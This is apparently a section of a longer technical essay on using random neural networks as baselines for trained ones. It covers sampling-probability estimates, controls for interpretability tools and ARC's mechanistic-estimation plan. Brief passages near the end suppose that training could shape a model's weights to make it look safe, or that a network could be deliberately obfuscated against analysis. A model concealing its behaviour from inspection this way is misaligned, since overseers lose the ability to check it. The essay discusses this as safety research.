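Even if the repaired conjecture is true, it is about random networks, and the networks people use are trained. Training moves a network far from a typical random draw, and how much we can infer about a trained network from a fact about random ones depends on how strongly training selects among possible networks.

### The odds of drawing a trained network

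*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance that randomly initializing Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, would produce a network that already behaves like the trained model. The paper counts two networks as behaving alike if the KL divergence between their predictions, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, is at most 0.01 nats. At that limit, the new network's probability for the next token is on average about 1% lower than the trained model's.

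The estimated chance was about one in 10^360,000,000. Scherlis and Belrose compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

The estimator for this number starts at the trained weights, moves in a random direction until the KL divergence reaches the limit, and records the distance r. In N dimensions, the volume of the region inside the limit is proportional to the average of r^N over all directions. The estimator also weights each point by its density under the initial Gaussian distribution. With N = 31 million, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts about 10^134,000 times as much. Nearly all the volume therefore lies in directions that random sampling almost never picks. The estimator is right on average, but in practice its estimates are nearly always far too low.

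Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by favouring directions in which the behaviour changes slowly. They find these directions from records that the training algorithm already keeps. An estimator that is right on average can give ten times the true value or more at most 10% of the time, so they treat larger estimates as better.

They say it is still unclear how close their estimates are to the truth, and one of their results suggests that the gap could be enormous. Almost every untrained network should pass a limit of 10 nats. An untrained language model spreads its predictions almost evenly over some 50,000 tokens, which puts it at most 10.8 nats (ln 50,000) from the trained model, and several nats closer after subtracting the trained model's own uncertainty about the next token. However, the estimated chance of passing grows with the limit as a power law with exponent N/2. Continuing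 that trend from 0.01 to 10 nats multiplies the chance by about 10^46,000,000, which still leaves it at about one in 10^310,000,000.

Part of this discrepancy arises because the region includes only networks reachable from the trained weights in a straight line without crossing the limit. One in 10^360,000,000 is best read as a lower bound on the chance of drawing a network that behaves like Pythia 31M.

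A tiny chance is also unremarkable in itself, because the criterion comes from the trained network's own behaviour. Any particular outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail, as with the table of 32 signs in the first section. We learn more by comparing networks. For example, the estimated chance fell throughout Pythia's training, steeply at first and then smoothly.

Scherlis and Belrose also trained two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one of them both to fit its training data and to do badly on a held-back set of images, so it generalised poorly. By the end of training, this "poisoned" version was less probable under the initial distribution than the normal one. It had been more probable until about 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

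### How much selection can change

These results fit the volume hypothesis, which is that training tends to produce the kinds of low-loss network that are more common at random initialisation. The strongest form of the hypothesis is that training is equivalent to drawing random networks until one has a low loss. Scherlis and Belrose cite experiments that used this method on very simple tasks, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those from ordinary training.

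*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) tests the hypothesis on trained networks. For each task, its experiments typically train between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starts until each one fits the training data perfectly, then count how often each set of test answers appears. Scherlis and Belrose read the results as evidence that training approximately follows the initial distribution. But they think the strong form of the hypothesis is probably false for real networks, and prefer a version that compares whole regions of low loss.

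If the strong form were true, a random baseline would put a limit on what trained networks do. Let p be the chance that a random network has some property, and q the chance that it has a low enough loss. Then

P(property, given low loss) = P(property and low loss)/q ≤ p/q.

Selection can therefore multiply a property's probability by at most 1/q. For the repaired property and the earlier network with n = 60 and 100 layers, p would be about 10^−466,000,000 if the outputs were independent. There are only about 10^1,700,000 such networks, so if we treat them as equally likely, q is at least about 10^−1,700,000 for any task that at least one of them can do. The property would therefore remain practically impossible whatever the network had learned. This is another reason to require that a property's probability be less than one divided by the number of networks.

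But the shared last layer raises p to at least about 10^−35. A random function has about a 10^−60 chance of getting 200 yes-or-no training labels right. If q were that small, p/q would be about 10^25, and a limit above 1 rules nothing out. Training on a few hundred labels could in principle make a one-in-10^35 property common.

### Random networks as a control for tools

Researchers check their tools for studying trained networks by running them on random ones. If a tool gives the same result for a trained network and a random one, that result is not evidence of anything that training produced.

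*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoders this way. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction is called a latent, and researchers try to work out what it represents from the text that activates it. There are too many latents to inspect by hand, so a language model usually writes the descriptions. A common test of a description is whether a language model can use it to tell which words activate the latent.

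Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights redrawn from Gaussians that match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token) left in place;
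- the model's actual weights before training;
- a control in which every token gets fresh random numbers each time it appears, so that the same word never looks the same twice.

They scored 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained ones. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers.

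A random transformer can get good scores because random weights preserve a lot of information about the input. If a list of activations x is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz with only a few nonzero entries in z, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, an equally sparse combination of new directions, so the individual words can still be recovered. One latent from the middle of an untrained Pythia 6.9B tracked the word "trainers" rather than a concept, responding to it in text about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes.

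The scores do not detect this difference, but Heap and colleagues found it with a simple measure of how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, whereas in randomised models most latents still responded mainly to one or a few tokens. They therefore conclude that the scores are inadequate and do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained models. They tested only one family of models.

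The choice of random network also mattered. The versions with matched means and variances resembled the trained model more closely than its initial weights did, especially in the size of the latents' activations. Heap and colleagues suspect that training changes the overall scale of the weights. Matching the scale includes one effect of training in the baseline.

### Tools that pass and tools that fail

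*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studies a network that designs molecules. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions on a network's activations, could read off properties such as drug-likeness, but they did almost as well on an untrained copy of the network. Across 32,054 molecules, training improved no property's score by more than 0.036, and the scores for molecular size and weight were slightly better without it.

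*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies the same control to a method that looks for features directly in a language model's activation dimensions. Of 175 target features, the method found none in untrained copies of two models and 11 in an untrained copy of a third, Mistral 7B. The untrained copies still scored above chance (0.5), because words with similar embeddings remain similar after random weights transform them. Each model had only one random copy, but the gap between trained and untrained models is much wider than for the molecule network.

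In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of each autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed that part at random values and trained the rest on Gemma 2 2B, a trained language model. These autoencoders scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on three standard tests: whether the latents have accurate descriptions, whether a single latent can identify a concept such as sentiment, and whether swapping latents changes one fact without disturbing others.

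| Study | Random part | Measure | Trained | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* | Whole network | Drug-likeness | 0.586 | 0.581 |
| *The Signs Were Always There* | Whole network (Qwen 3.5-4B) | Feature detection | 0.801 | 0.608 |
| *The Signs Were Always There* | Whole network (Gemma 3-4B) | Feature detection | 0.763 | 0.603 |
| *The Signs Were Always There* | Whole network (Mistral 7B) | Feature detection | 0.844 | 0.679 |
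| Korznikov and colleagues | Part of the autoencoder | Accurate descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Part of the autoencoder | Identifying concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Part of the autoencoder | Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of Korznikov and colleagues' figures come from a baseline that was only partly random. Their most successful baseline let each latent's direction move during training as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more. This leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction can reach a cosine of up to 0.6 with one orthogonal to its starting direction, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the directions could not move at all, the score for editing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The autoencoder then reproduced 0.58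 of the activations' variance, compared with 0.79 when the directions could move within the limit and 0.85 when they were trained without it.

Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment doesn't have this problem. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features. They present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

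A random control can also strengthen a finding. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to detect how fine-tuning, extra training on examples of good answers, changes a model. Repeating the analysis with random directions gave an equally clear signal, so the signal does not depend on what the autoencoder learned, though the check used only one set of random directions.

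*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes making comparisons with random networks routine. One of its examples, a set of correlations between sentiment and the activations of a randomised BERT, disappears after the standard correction for testing many things at once. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network. For linear probes, a formal test against randomised networks removes some false discoveries and makes other effects look substantially smaller.

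*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also warns that passing such a test is only weak support for an explanation, since several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained network equally well. Comparing the network with a random one can show that there is something to explain, but not which explanation is right.

### Checking a tool and measuring surprise

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings of brain activity. It describes its random-weight models as "a matched reference, not a permutation null" and uses them to show whether training improves the prediction of brain responses beyond what the architecture already provides.

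A few random networks are enough for this comparison. It works regardless of how their outputs on different inputs depend on one another, or how rare any behaviour is. The bias of random networks towards simple functions even helps, because a control should include any structure the architecture produces without training.

To say how surprising a behaviour is, on the other hand, we need a probability, so the points in the last two sections about shared layers and rare properties apply. We may learn little about a trained network even from a correct probability. Random networks almost never write a grammatical sentence, and neither does anything else that lacks the relevant structure, so a language model's grammatical writing only confirms that training had an effect. It is more useful to ask whether there is still a coincidence to explain after we account for the known effects of training,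 and this requires a null model that includes those effects.

### Carrying estimates through training

ARC's plan for trained networks can be read as an attempt to build such a null model gradually. Wu and colleagues say that cumulant propagation has good guarantees only at initialisation and would not work well throughout training.

Training can make higher-order relations important, like the earlier one between two coin flips and their product. A random network contains many small relations among three or more neurons, but its weights combine them with random signs, so they largely cancel. Training can produce weights that make them add up. This is a difficulty because there are far too many possible relations to track them all.

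ARC therefore wants advice that identifies the relations to track, and an algorithm to update it at every training step. If each update keeps the advice good enough for the new weights, the estimate will still be accurate at the end of training. ARC expects this inductive step to be much harder than the base case of random networks.

ARC has also stated this as a version of the matching sampling principle. A training algorithm turns a string of random bits into weights, using the bits to choose the starting point and the order of the training data. An explaining algorithm receives the same bits and produces the advice, taking at most a constant factor longer than training. Averaged over the random bits, the resulting estimates must be as accurate as those from sampling. If explaining took as long as training, the total time would double, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding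 a catastrophe.

ARC gives an example to show why the estimator need not verify the advice. A training algorithm tries many random networks and keeps the one with the most unusual average output. No structure in the weights explains that average, so the estimator has no short explanation to verify. But the explaining algorithm has access to the search, so its advice can be that the average is unusual by chance.

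### Weights that look typical

The advice could also be a new probability distribution over weights, under which the trained weights look like a typical draw. Wu and colleagues suggest splitting the weights into a random part and a structured part that training selected to lower the loss.

For example, suppose a neuron has 1,000 incoming weights, initially drawn with mean 0 and variance 1/1,000, and training adds 0.01 to each. This shift is less than a third of the weights' standard deviation, so no individual weight looks odd. But the sum of the weights, which is usually between −2 and 2, is now around 10. A sum that large has a probability of about 10^−23 under the initial distribution, but is expected under a Gaussian with mean 0.01 and the same variance. The advice is a single number, the new mean. We can then use the new distribution to test whether anything else about the neuron is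 surprising.

ARC's Michael Winer relates this to two measures of complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. For random weights, that program is about as long as the list of weights, even though the only important fact about them is that they are random. Sophistication measures a string's structure without its noise. It is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes a set in which the string is a typical member.

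Winer's example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, which learned without a training set. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to determine all its weights. But that description is of little use for estimating anything quickly, because getting the weights from it requires repeating the whole training run. Winer suggests the advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run.

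### Progress on one trained layer

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network has one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer are random, and only the weights after it are trained. Even in this network, cumulant propagation is not expected to work, because the largest cumulants are not necessarily the low-order ones.

ARC instead proposes approximating the last preactivation by a polynomial in the inputs and using the polynomial's Hermite coefficients as the advice. The advice has room for all the necessary coefficients as long as the number of samples to match, 1/ε², is smaller than the hidden layer's width. ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn these coefficients alongside training.

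The preactivation's mean, variance and higher cumulants are infinite sums of products of these coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is enough time to approximate the sums by brute force. For a smaller but still large layer, ARC needs a way to recognise which terms are negligible, and in 2025 it had only part of a solution. It acknowledged that the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

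The proofs also assume Gaussian inputs, whereas the questions people ask a chatbot follow a distribution that nobody can write down. Winer would allow an estimator to learn about that distribution from samples, because nothing has shaped the world's data to make a model look safe, whereas training may have shaped the model's weights that way. He says that ARC has spent very little time on this problem.

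ARC ultimately wants developers to train networks against mechanistic estimates of catastrophic behaviour. Wu and colleagues tried a harmless version of this. They trained one network to imitate another of a different width by lowering a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. The method worked as a demonstration but did not beat ordinary training.

### ARC's own doubts

ARC doesn't think that a structured distribution over weights will work quite as stated, because of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Suppose a network applies such a function to its own weights and uses the output to decide how to process its input. The output might have a simple structure that explains the network's behaviour, even though the weights look completely random. A compressed description of the weights would then miss that structure, and ARC would need to describe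 the function's output instead.

Any analysis of a network's finished weights may fail if someone has deliberately obfuscated the network, so ARC proposes to watch training and record structure as it appears.

Watching helps only if ARC can recognise structure and write it down. Winer says that ARC has no complete list of the kinds of structure that can occur and no good general way of encoding them. He says it also lacks even one non-trivial example in which it fully understands a strange behaviour, the structure behind it and the advice that corrects the estimate. He thinks that good examples in simple models of computation would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find any would be "a huge red flag".
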